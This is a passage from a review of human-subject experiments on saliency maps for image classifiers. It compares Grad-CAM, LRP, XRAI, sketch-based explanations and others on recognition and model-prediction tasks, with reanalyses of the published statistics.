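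Lu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's success to its coarse grid, which has only 7 by 7 positions in this network and so produces mostly connected areas. A connected patch of a photograph keeps its texture and shape, whereas the same number of scattered pixels shows only isolated colours. They also point out that Guided Backpropagation traces the outlines of objects more accurately. A viewer might recognise a cat at once from that method's pencil-like map, but in this game the map only determined which parts of the photograph were visible, and thin lines reveal very little of the cat. The result is therefore good evidence for regions when the map is used to mask the photograph, but much weaker evidence about maps that people look at directly.

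The same experiment shows that the map that best helps people recognize an image may not be the most faithful to the classifier. When the classifier received only the highest-ranked pixels, it too did best with Grad-CAM. When it received the photographs without those pixels, removing the ones chosen by Guided Backpropagation hurt its performance most. On food photographs, removing Grad-CAM's choices hurt performance less than removing pixels at random. This second test is unreliable, because deleting scattered pixels resembles adding noise, which can confuse a classifier regardless of which pixels are deleted. Still, using people's guesses to decide which map is most faithful would mean relying on the first test and ignoring the second.

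### When the more detailed map did better

A later study makes the case for regions less clear. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) gradually revealed each of 102 photographs from 17 classes over one minute, in 15 steps four seconds apart. Participants typed their guesses and could try again until the minute ended. The 76 registered participants completed 3,836 rounds.

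The pixels appeared in an order set by one of four maps. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation produced a detailed pixel-level map, and occlusion produced a blocky region-based one. A prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical parts learned in training, produced a 7-by-7 grid that the researchers enlarged. The fourth map came from people who had brushed over the parts of each photograph they thought would help someone recognise it.

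| Source of the map | Rounds with a correct answer | Average pixels shown | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 3,007 | 1.63 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 84% | 3,332 | 1.49 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 | 1.49 |
| Prototype network | 88% | 4,662 | 1.55 |

The prototype network leads partly because the rules let its viewers see more of the photograph before time ran out. Its maps could reveal up to a sixth of the photograph, while the other two methods usually stopped at a tenth. In 90 percent of the rounds that people got right, they needed no more than about 6,500 pixels with occlusion or Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and no more than about 9,000 with the prototype network.

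The comparison between occlusion and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation is fairer, and the pixel-level maps from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation scored 9 points higher. If the rounds were evenly divided, each method had about 960, so the gap is probably not due to chance, although the experiment used only 102 photographs. The pixel-level maps are also more complex, judging by file size. Dawoud and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which heatmap files for a ResNet-50 averaged 694 bytes with occlusion and 2,928 bytes with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

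Yet leaving out the human maps, occlusion needed the fewest pixels on 50 of the 102 photographs, compared with 35 for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and 17 for the prototype network. Occlusion's few solid blocks seem to work very well when they land on something distinctive and badly otherwise. Dawoud and colleagues found that occlusion did particularly poorly on rockets, while Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did particularly well on aeroplanes.

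Pixel-level maps did much better here than in the earlier guessing game because the two experiments used different kinds. Such maps range from speckle to a finely shaded object, and the experiments used maps from different ends of that range. This study used a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that, unlike plain gradients, spreads scores evenly across neighbouring inputs at the lowest layers, which lowers the resolution somewhat and probably leaves fewer isolated dots.

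Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods explain about as well as people do. The human maps are a reasonable standard for judging how well a map shows someone what an object is, because the people who made them were trying to show that. But an attribution method is meant to show what evidence the classifier used. The maps from occlusion and the prototype network had little or no correlation with the human maps, and those from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation had only a weak correlation, so people were recognising objects from quite different evidence. Their answers do not show which evidence the classifier had used.

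The researchers warn that showing only the top 10 to 15 percent of an image may hide signs that a model has learned a shortcut. They also left out evidence against the label. In the invented wolf example, the misleading display that hid the snow would get a perfect score in a guessing game, because everyone who saw it would correctly say "wolf".

### The best map for naming was the least liked

In *MorphoSHAP*, 43 participants named objects from masks of equal size, using 150 photographs, each from a different class. They were right 91.7 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7 percent with MorphoSHAP's own regions, which follow connected bright or dark shapes in the image. Their accuracy with two other region-based methods was 85.6 and 81.6 percent. The 2-point difference between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance.

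However, when participants chose the best of three heatmaps, they picked MorphoSHAP 60.1 percent of the time and Grad-CAM only 15.2 percent. They had been told to avoid overly broad regions, which may have counted against Grad-CAM's soft blobs. Even so, people's opinion of a heatmap evidently doesn't predict well how much the area it marks will help them name the object. MorphoSHAP did have the shortest median answer time, 6.78 seconds, so its clean shapes may have saved some effort.

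### XRAI and Grad-CAM on different kinds of image

All these experiments used photographs of things (dishes, animals and vehicles). Müller and colleagues suspected that the kind of image would matter, so they chose three kinds. The first kind showed single objects, either lighthouses or windmills. The second showed offices and dining rooms, which are defined by several objects and how they relate to one another. The third showed deserts and wheat fields, which are defined by properties of the whole view, such as colour and openness.

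The researchers used 20 photographs of each kind and explained the same classifier, a ResNet-152, with XRAI and with Grad-CAM. Both methods highlight regions, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing them. A black mask covered all but the 5 percent of each photograph that the method ranked highest. For comparison, they also made masks from the areas that other people had looked at or drawn around. Participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second, then the visible 5 percent, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

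In the first experiment, with 24 participants, a mismatched label could come from any other class. That made many trials too easy, because nobody needs to identify a dark square to know that it isn't part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore paired each class only with its closest rival, so that a lighthouse could be mislabelled only as a windmill. Afterwards, 32 people from the two experiments rated how well each visible area depicted its class, from 1 to 10. These are the ratings and the results of the second experiment:

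| | Grad-CAM | XRAI | Drawn by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, objects | 15.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Errors, indoor scenes | 6.0% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Errors, landscapes | 15.0% | 19.4% | 10.4% |
| Response time, objects | 1,059 ms | 947 ms | 828 ms |
| Response time, indoor scenes | 976 ms | 1,292 ms | 995 ms |
| Response time, landscapes | 1,002 ms | 1,088 ms | 947 ms |
| Rating, objects | 6.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
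| Rating, indoor scenes | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Rating, landscapes | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |

XRAI was easier to read for objects and Grad-CAM for indoor scenes, both by a large margin. Reporting only the average over all the images would hide this reversal, because the two methods had similar overall error rates, 12.0 percent for Grad-CAM and 14.4 percent for XRAI.

The indoor result is the best supported, since it appeared in both experiments and in the ratings. XRAI's advantage for objects was significant in the second experiment and the ratings but not in the first experiment, where the error rates were 9.2 and 11.9 percent. For landscapes, Grad-CAM was significantly better in the first experiment and the ratings but not in the second experiment.

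The masks may explain why. Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and miss the top, which distinguishes the two. XRAI favours areas with clear edges because it builds its regions from segments of the photograph. In indoor scenes, it marked chair seats, table legs, windows and computer screens. A screen shown without its surroundings is just a dark rectangle. Grad-CAM's looser areas more often included the dishes on a dining table. In wheat fields, XRAI sometimes marked a tree.

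Simplifying a saliency map to a tidy region with crisp edges therefore works when an image's meaning comes from one object, but fails when the meaning depends on what surrounds that object. Kapishnikov and colleagues developed XRAI using object-centred photographs, which may be why this failure did not appear in their tests.

The cut-off probably matters as much as the method. Müller and colleagues also gave the masked photographs to the classifier. With 5 percent of the image visible, it identified no indoor scenes from any of the masks, even with five guesses among 365 classes. As the visible area grew, XRAI overtook the other maps at about 25 percent, and above 30 percent the classifier's top five guesses included the right answer about 90 percent of the time. For objects, larger areas didn't help the classifier, and with XRAI they made its results worse. Nobody tested people with larger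 areas, so people's poor results with XRAI on indoor scenes may be due to the 5 percent cut-off rather than the method.

The set of images was also narrow, with only two classes of each kind. The objects were all tall buildings recognisable by their tops, and Grad-CAM might do better on objects that are equally recognisable from any part. Each participant saw the same 60 photographs through all four kinds of mask, so some may have remembered a lighthouse from an earlier block. Balancing the order of the blocks protects the overall averages from this effect, but not necessarily the differences between kinds of image.

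### From a saliency map to a sketch

Instead of cutting a hole in a mask, Zhang and colleagues redraw the important parts as a sketch. Their system, SketchXplain, works in four steps:

1. The classifier predicts a set of named concepts, then uses only those concepts to choose a label. For facial expressions the concepts are muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or a raised cheek.
2. Grad-CAM produces a map for each concept. The system adds the maps together, giving more weight to the concepts that matter most for the label.
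3. A separate network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the combined map fades the lines in unimportant areas.
4. The system places 24 curved strokes, mostly on the strongest remaining lines, and adjusts them over 1,000 rounds.

The adjustments rely on CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a phrase with similar meanings end up close together. Write $z_s$ for the sketch, $z_x$ for the input image and $z_y$ for the predicted label. The system minimises

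$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa\,\kappa$$

The first term keeps the sketch close to the image, the second brings it closer to the label, and the third penalises strokes with high curvature $\kappa$. The weights are small ($\lambda_t = 0.1$ and $\lambda_\kappa = 0.01$), and the last 300 rounds omit the label term so that finer details can stabilise.

### Faces seen for a fraction of a second

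To find out how quickly people could read such sketches, Zhang and colleagues showed them for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. Of 466 people recruited online, 176 passed a screening test of whether they could interpret the displays and recognise the muscle movements. Each of the 176 then completed 72 trials, in which they saw a cross for a second, random lines for a tenth of a second, the picture, and then random lines again. They selected up to three facial cues they had seen and chose one of six expressions, so a random guess at the expression would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

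There were six kinds of picture:

- the photograph itself;
- a Grad-CAM map alone;
- a masked photograph, in which the map hid the less important parts;
- an outline of the facial features;
- a sketch by CLIPasso, an earlier system that takes no account of the concepts;
- a SketchXplain sketch.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's label. The main comparisons were:

| Better display | Compared with | Measure | p |
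|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Photograph, at 33 ms | Expression | < 0.0011 |
| SketchXplain | Photograph, at 33 ms | Expression | 0.0070 |
| SketchXplain | CLIPasso | Expression | < 0.0032 |
| SketchXplain | All but the photograph, above 33 ms | Facial cues | < 0.0001 |
| SketchXplain | Outline | Cues around the mouth and nose | < 0.0001 |

At 33 milliseconds, a few lines conveyed an expression better than the full photograph did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photograph held too much detail to take in. With longer exposures, the photograph worked best, as expected, because it contained the most information. Saliency maps worked worst, and they were the only display on which extra time did not help. People who saw them tended to answer "neutral" whatever the expression.

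This is the clearest evidence so far that people can understand a simpler picture faster, but the p-values do not give the size of the advantage. The statistical analysis, which also included expression and exposure time, explained only about 20 percent of the variation in people's answers. The advantage over the photograph also applies to a glimpse of a thirtieth of a second, and most people have longer than that to look at an explanation.

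### What the face experiment can and cannot establish

The result for saliency maps is less damning than it looks, because a heatmap only marks where to look in a photograph. A bright patch over the mouth shows that the mouth matters, but without the photograph the viewer cannot tell a smile from a scowl. In a separate set of interviews with 19 people, one participant reported that they "don't see any semantics about the face or the expression" in the bare maps. Zhang and colleagues left out the photograph so that it could not give away the answer. That is a sensible precaution for testing sketches, but it removes what a heatmap refers to.

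The masked photograph is a fairer comparison, though it has the advantage of showing parts of the original. It did better than the bare map, but viewers still tended to answer "neutral" unless they saw it for more than 133 milliseconds, and they recalled fewer facial cues than with SketchXplain. So the sketches seem to have had a speed advantage that wasn't due only to hiding the photograph.

The sketches may not explain how the classifier reached its label. Zhang and colleagues call them rationalisations, meaning plausible accounts that need not follow the model's computation. The classifier supplies the label, the concepts and the map, but a separate network draws the lines and CLIP scores the result. If the classifier mistook an angry face for a happy one, the label term would push the sketch towards "happy" too. A viewer might then agree with the classifier because the sketch hid the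 mistake.

The outlines show this more clearly, because an algorithm traced them from landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, without using the classifier. They contain no information about why the classifier chose a label, yet participants did better with them than with the photograph at 33 milliseconds. Participants were judging which expression the picture conveyed, as instructed, not predicting what the classifier would say.

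### Sketches over skin lesions

Most people can read a face from a few lines, but a mole is less familiar. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to skin lesions, they therefore put the photograph back and drew the sketches on top of it. The classifier separated melanoma from benign lesions with 85.8 percent accuracy, using four concepts that doctors teach the public to look for: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and large diameter. Simple formulas supplied the training labels for these concepts. One measure of border irregularity, for a lesion of perimeter $P$ and area $A$, was

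$$\frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

which equals 1 for a perfect circle and rises as the edge becomes more ragged. The researchers switched off the label term this time, because CLIP had not learned from medical images.

Ten people without clinical training each looked at 15 to 20 lesions and talked through their diagnoses. They found heatmaps too blurred to show where a lesion ended. Masked photographs contained uneven shades of grey, which one participant mistook for variation in the lesion's colour, a warning sign of melanoma. A CLIPasso sketch that cut across a lesion made another participant wrongly think the lesion was asymmetrical.

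Participants were more positive about SketchXplain, whose darker strokes drew their attention to uneven corners. But they also found that it took more effort than a plain outline, and one said the lines took time to understand. The researchers analysed what participants said and did not score their diagnoses, so the study suggests how people might use such drawings but does not show whether they diagnose better with them.

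One participant said that the disconnected lines in a SketchXplain drawing helped confirm that a lesion's border was irregular, and that a smooth outline would have led to a different judgement. The border may well have been irregular, but the system builds every drawing from a fixed number of separate strokes, so gaps can appear around a smooth lesion too. A viewer cannot tell whether a gap comes from the lesion's border or from the way the system draws.

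## Experiments in which people predict the model

Model-prediction tasks directly test whether people can predict a classifier's output, which they may be unable to do even when they can name what a saliency map depicts. In forward simulation, the most common version, people study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see the output for one input and predict the output for an altered version. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that experiments with human participants are difficult to scale, but that language models used in their place can bypass the explanation.

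### Maps of cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an early test with 64 people who had a technical background. The model was a VGG16 network that could identify 20 kinds of object, including several in one photograph. The researchers chose not to maximize its accuracy because they wanted to know whether people could learn the network's limitations as well as its strengths.

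Each participant predicted whether the network would detect a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. The network was right about six, missed the animal in four, and detected an absent animal in the other four. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones and the network's outputs for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about. Half of each group also saw the network's scores for its top ten classes.

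Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7 percent of the model's answers, compared with 55.1 percent for those who did not (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per person over 14 photographs. Showing class scores made no significant difference, and confidence was similar in all groups.

People overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right on 67.3 percent of the photographs when it was right on only 42.9 percent. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses.

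In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give different figures for false alarms and misses, 49.2 and 43.8 percent. These match whole numbers of answers from the 32 people who saw maps, which makes it possible to reconstruct counts that the paper does not print:

| What the network did | Predictions per group | Correct with maps | Correct without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the animal | 192 | 153 | 152 |
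| Reported an absent animal | 128 | 63 | 57 |
| Missed the animal | 128 | 56 | 38 |
| All photographs | 448 | 272 | 247 |

If the reconstruction is right, almost all the gain came from photographs that the network got wrong, and most of it from misses. People most needed help with the photographs the network got wrong, but even with maps they foresaw fewer than half of the mistakes. The misses involved only four photographs, so one or two of them could account for much of the difference. Alqaraawi and colleagues also caution against firm conclusions about each type of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

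The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features they listed were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 percent among those who did not see maps. Map viewers mentioned the background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage, since contrast or lighting may affect the network's answer without belonging to particular pixels.

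Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a map doesn't show how much the model's score would fall without a highlighted feature. Maps for animals the model missed were nearly empty, because a map can mark only evidence that is present. Drawing the maps more clearly wouldn't solve either problem.

### Six attribution methods and three tasks

Alqaraawi and colleagues used only one attribution method, so their experiment can't show whether people learn more from some maps than from others. Colin and colleagues compared six methods. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, after excluding those who failed their checks.

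Each person belonged to one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw saliency maps from a different method. One group saw no maps, and the last saw a placebo, a map of the parts of the photograph that naturally catch the eye, computed without the model.

The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers and, except in the no-map group, the maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps for these because a map can reveal the answer. If a method drew a circle for one class and a square for the other, participants could predict perfectly without learning anything about the model. Participants could look back at earlier examples, so they did not have to rely on memory.

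The three tasks were:

- **Wolves and huskies.** The classifier relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had trained. Half of its answers were wrong, so participants who simply named the animal would do badly.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have no telltale difference in outline. Participants had to notice details such as the veins or the leaf margin.
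- **Foxes.** A ResNet-50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and again half of the answers were wrong.

To compare the groups, Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had seen maps by the accuracy of people who had not:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$. $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without maps. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM gave these results:

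| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy without maps | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Ratio | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The overall utility score is defined as the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published scores match the simple average of the ratios. Grad-CAM scores 1.34, an average gain of about 21 percentage points.

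The full results were:

| Maps | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Bold figures mark a significant improvement over seeing no maps. Scores cannot be compared across tasks, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without maps. People without maps averaged 75 percent on leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, slightly below Grad-CAM's result for wolves and huskies.

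On the images of wolves and huskies, the two methods that produce region-based maps did best. A coarse patch is enough to show that a classifier relies on the snow. This result is stronger evidence for simple maps than any guessing game provides, because people had to learn something about the model that contradicted what they could see.

Maps that highlight regions had no such advantage in the leaf task, perhaps because leaf veins and margins are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid. Plain gradients, whose maps are among the noisiest, tied for the highest score. The experiment shows that people can learn from pixel-level maps, but not that these maps were better, since people averaged 84.8 percent with plain gradients and 82.6 percent with Grad-CAM.

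Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it was the only one that helped significantly on two tasks. Grad-CAM has a higher average score on those tasks, but most of its advantage comes from the task with wolves and huskies.

No method helped people with the foxes, where those without maps were right about 60 percent of the time. The placebo scored slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third. Colin and colleagues take the scores below 1 as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small.

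### Why six methods say little about complexity

Colin and colleagues also tested whether people learned more from simpler maps. They estimated each map's complexity by compressing it as a JPEG, then compared complexity with the utility scores. The correlation was strong for wolves and huskies, where the method with the simplest maps was the most useful. The result for leaves was inconclusive, and the maps did not help people with foxes, so there was no benefit to explain. The researchers describe the overall link as weak "but possibly existing".

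A correlation across six methods is weak evidence even when it looks strong. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. An observed correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. Even if complexity had no effect, the simplest of the six methods would be the most useful one time in six by chance. With more participants, a study could measure each method's usefulness more precisely, but the correlation would still be based on only six points.

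The six methods also fall into two groups. Four use gradients to score every pixel, while Grad-CAM and occlusion score larger areas. The correlation may therefore reflect a single comparison between the two groups, which differ in much more than complexity.

File size is also a doubtful measure of perceived complexity, especially since hard edges inflate JPEG files. Colin and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression matched people's ratings of natural images well, but accept that it may not reflect visual complexity perfectly. Other automatic measures have done poorly on charts and diagrams. In *Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Shannon entropy had a correlation of just 0.019 with the perceived complexity of visualizations, and three other measures correlated only weakly with perceived complexity.

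Complexity can't easily explain why all six methods failed on the fox task, because the fox maps were about as complex as the maps in the tasks where people did benefit. It might still explain why one method beats another on the same task. Faithfulness can't easily explain the failure either. Colin and colleagues measured it by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the model's output fell. The fox maps were not unusually unfaithful, and on the other two tasks the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

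Colin and colleagues therefore put more weight on how similar the two classes look. They compared the image regions that each method highlighted in the two classes using LPIPS, a neural-network measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The maps were less useful when these regions were more alike. For foxes, every method highlighted regions that looked much the same in both species. This fits their argument that a map shows where to look but not what matters there.

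The similarity result pools all the methods and tasks, so it has more data points than the complexity result. But it covers only three pairs of classes, and the foxes differed from the other pairs in more than similarity. In the fox task, participants were trying to understand the mistakes of a large general-purpose network, whereas the husky classifier had one planted bias that applied throughout. An experiment with many pairs of classes, some similar and some not, could separate the effect of similarity from the effects of these other differences.

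### Maps made to be simple

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested the value of simplicity in another way, by designing a map to be as easy to read as possible. Their experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, used participants with machine learning experience. They chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because these gave the simplest maps of the methods they considered, with few highlighted regions and little noise. They also drew artificial "oracle" maps by simple rules, so that most images with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting.

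In one task, participants chose the better of two models for detecting trains and buses. One model had learned from mislabelled photographs and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer when part of a photograph was blurred. Everyone first studied 32 examples. Some people saw saliency maps only with these examples, while others also saw maps during the test.

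None of the 12 comparisons with the no-map groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. With oracle maps visible throughout, people chose the better model 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent without maps. On the blurring task, the figures were 68.1 percent with oracle maps and 56.9 percent without maps. People choosing a model did best, at 80.0 percent, when they saw SmoothGrad maps only in training, and worst, at 48.9 percent, when they also saw them in the test.

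The samples were too small to show that simple maps are useless. The published percentages imply about six people in most groups. For choosing a model, the results are compatible with the oracle maps causing anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have detected very small improvements.

Participants' written descriptions suggest how a simple map could both help and hurt. In the model-choice task, 41.7 percent of those who saw oracle maps mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with 16.7 percent of those without maps. In the blurring task, blurring did not change the model's answer if it had reported no train or bus. Of the people without maps, 83.3 percent described this simple pattern, compared with 33.3 percent of those with oracle maps and 12.5 percent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. People who saw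 maps may have concentrated on the highlighted details and missed the pattern in the model's answers, much as viewers of the cat and horse maps paid less attention to colour and background.

### Estimating how accurate a classifier is

In the larger experiment by Kares and colleagues, people estimated how often a ResNet-50 image classifier was right. The researchers recruited graduates in information and communication technology and assigned each person to see maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The images came from 12 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The paper reports a final sample of 168 people in its methods section, but 166 in its abstract and results.

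For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated the percentage of images from that class that the classifier would label correctly. They then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
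| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

People who saw Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than those who saw Guided Backpropagation (p = 0.03) or LIME (p < 0.01). For single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not Guided Backpropagation. In their original plan, Kares and colleagues had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best, reasoning that human perception favours edges over surfaces.

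The advantage of 2 or 3 points is small compared with an average error of about 20. There was no group without maps, so even the Grad-CAM group may have done no better than people who saw only the photographs. Each single photograph had two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time, and the best group was wrong 37 percent of the time.

The display may have caused part of the difference. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was only faintly visible, and Guided Backpropagation had a plain background. Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph above every map to limit this problem, but only the Grad-CAM group could see the scores on a clear photograph without having to match two pictures.

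Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the methods. The confidence intervals make differences of more than about 0.4 points unlikely, which is fairly good evidence that the three kinds of map inspired similar levels of trust. Every participant saw maps, so the experiment did not test whether maps themselves affect trust. The most satisfied group was also the most accurate, but the margins were too small for anyone to identify the better method from the satisfaction ratings.

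The instructions also complicate the accuracy results. Kares and colleagues told participants that a classifier is probably working well if its map highlights distinctive features of the object, and may perform poorly if the map highlights something else. Participants had to pass a comprehension test that included this rule before they could start the experiment. Because they had learned the rule, their estimates depended partly on alignment. This may be why, for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, participants made significantly smaller errors when a larger share of the map's scores fell inside a box around the object. The rule would fail for a classifier that labels images correctly by relying on the background.

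### A reanalysis of the complexity results

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made smaller errors on the classes with simpler maps. They did this separately for each attribution method, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different methods. Their two measures of map complexity were entropy and sparseness. A positive number in the table means that errors in estimated accuracy grew as the measure increased, and an asterisk marks a significant result:

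| Change in error, in points | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit of sparseness | +13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Per unit of entropy | −15.26* | +9.03* | −1.38 |

The paper treats low sparseness as a sign of a concise map. On that reading, Guided Backpropagation maps that were simpler by one measure went with larger errors, while those that were simpler by the other went with smaller errors. Grad-CAM showed the reverse pattern. Kares and colleagues conclude that complexity measures mostly do not match human understanding, and that developers may have to choose between the two.

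The conflict disappears if sparseness is read as the Gini index, as in the earlier comparison of the three methods' averages. The paper describes sparseness as a count of non-zero scores, but its published figures fit the index that Quantus computes. Grad-CAM's average sparseness was 0.43. Suppose this meant that 43 percent of the pixels had non-zero scores. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, that would be about 21,500 pixels. The entropy could then be no higher than

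$$\ln 21{,}500 \approx 9.98$$

but the paper reports 10.49. The sparseness figure therefore can't be the share of non-zero pixels, whereas it is compatible with the Gini index.

With the direction corrected, the results for each method read as follows:

- **Guided Backpropagation:** more concentrated maps went with smaller errors by both measures. An increase of 0.1 in the Gini index went with an error 4.6 points smaller.
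- **LIME:** more concentrated maps went with smaller errors by the Gini index, by 1.3 points for the same increase. Entropy had no significant effect.
- **Grad-CAM:** more diffuse maps went with smaller errors. Only the entropy result was significant, but the Gini index pointed the same way.

This reanalysis reinterprets the same numbers. It removes the apparent contradiction between the two measures, and the results for Guided Backpropagation and LIME now give some support to the case for simplicity. Grad-CAM, the method with which people did best, remains a clear exception. One possible reason is that extra marks in a thin-line drawing look like clutter, while a broader Grad-CAM blob covers more of the object that participants had learned to look for.

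Kares and colleagues tested 21 links between properties of the maps and people's errors, and 12 were statistically significant. All of these links are less certain than their p-values suggest. Everyone in a group saw maps for the same 12 classes, so each link depends on 12 values of the complexity measure, however many people took part. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, which probably makes the p-values too low.

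More concentrated maps could be linked to better estimates even if nobody used the maps. Suppose a participant estimates that the model is 75 percent accurate on every class. The error will be 5 points for a class with a true accuracy of 80 percent and 35 points for a class with a true accuracy of 40 percent. If the first class has more concentrated maps, concentration will seem to improve people's estimates. Testing a group without maps would have revealed such a pattern, as would showing half of the participants a simpler drawing of the same scores for each class.

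### Changing one property and keeping the appearance constant

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises comparisons like those by Colin and colleagues and Kares and colleagues because the maps differed in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as faithfulness. Its own experiment varied only faithfulness, and used line charts instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on recognising an object.

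Each chart was a wandering line of 200 points. The researchers added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random position. A simulated AI labelled the chart "A" for an added peak and "B" for an added valley. The line had natural bumps of similar size, so people needed the coloured highlight to find the added one. The highlight covered all of the added peak or valley in one condition. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways to reduce the overlap to 85, 70 or 55 percent, without changing its colours, smoothness or general look.

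The 200 participants predicted the AI's label for 20 charts and learned the right answer after each. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, still with the highlights visible:

| Overlap with the part that mattered | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| People who could name the rule | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

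People did little better than guessing when the overlap was 70 percent or less. It is unclear whether they really did worse at 85 percent overlap than at 100 percent, since the confidence interval runs from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. These results don't show how far a saliency map can safely be simplified, because shifting a highlight both hides relevant evidence and marks irrelevant evidence, while a stricter threshold only hides some of the relevant evidence. They do show that a display can become almost useless when it marks a slightly different place, even if it looks just as clear.

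Viewers could not reliably tell from the display whether the highlights were correct. Forty percent of people in the group with 70 percent overlap and 37 percent in the group with 55 percent overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those who saw fully correct highlights.

In the group that saw a correct highlight in one continuous region, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the labels correctly. The highlight showed them where to look, but they had to discover that the direction of the bump mattered. Colin and colleagues blame the same gap between knowing where to look and knowing what matters there for the failure with foxes, and here it appeared even with a simple rule and a single region. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what the AI used, and didn't mention the line underneath.

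Baer and colleagues suggest applying their approach to sparsity, which would mean varying how concentrated the highlights are while controlling their correctness. Their results also give a reason to ask participants for more than predictions, because only 12 of the 23 people who did well with correct highlights named the rule. Another 9 described a different rule, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, but others may have learned to use the highlights without understanding what the AI was responding to.

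## Trust, satisfaction and agreement with wrong outputs

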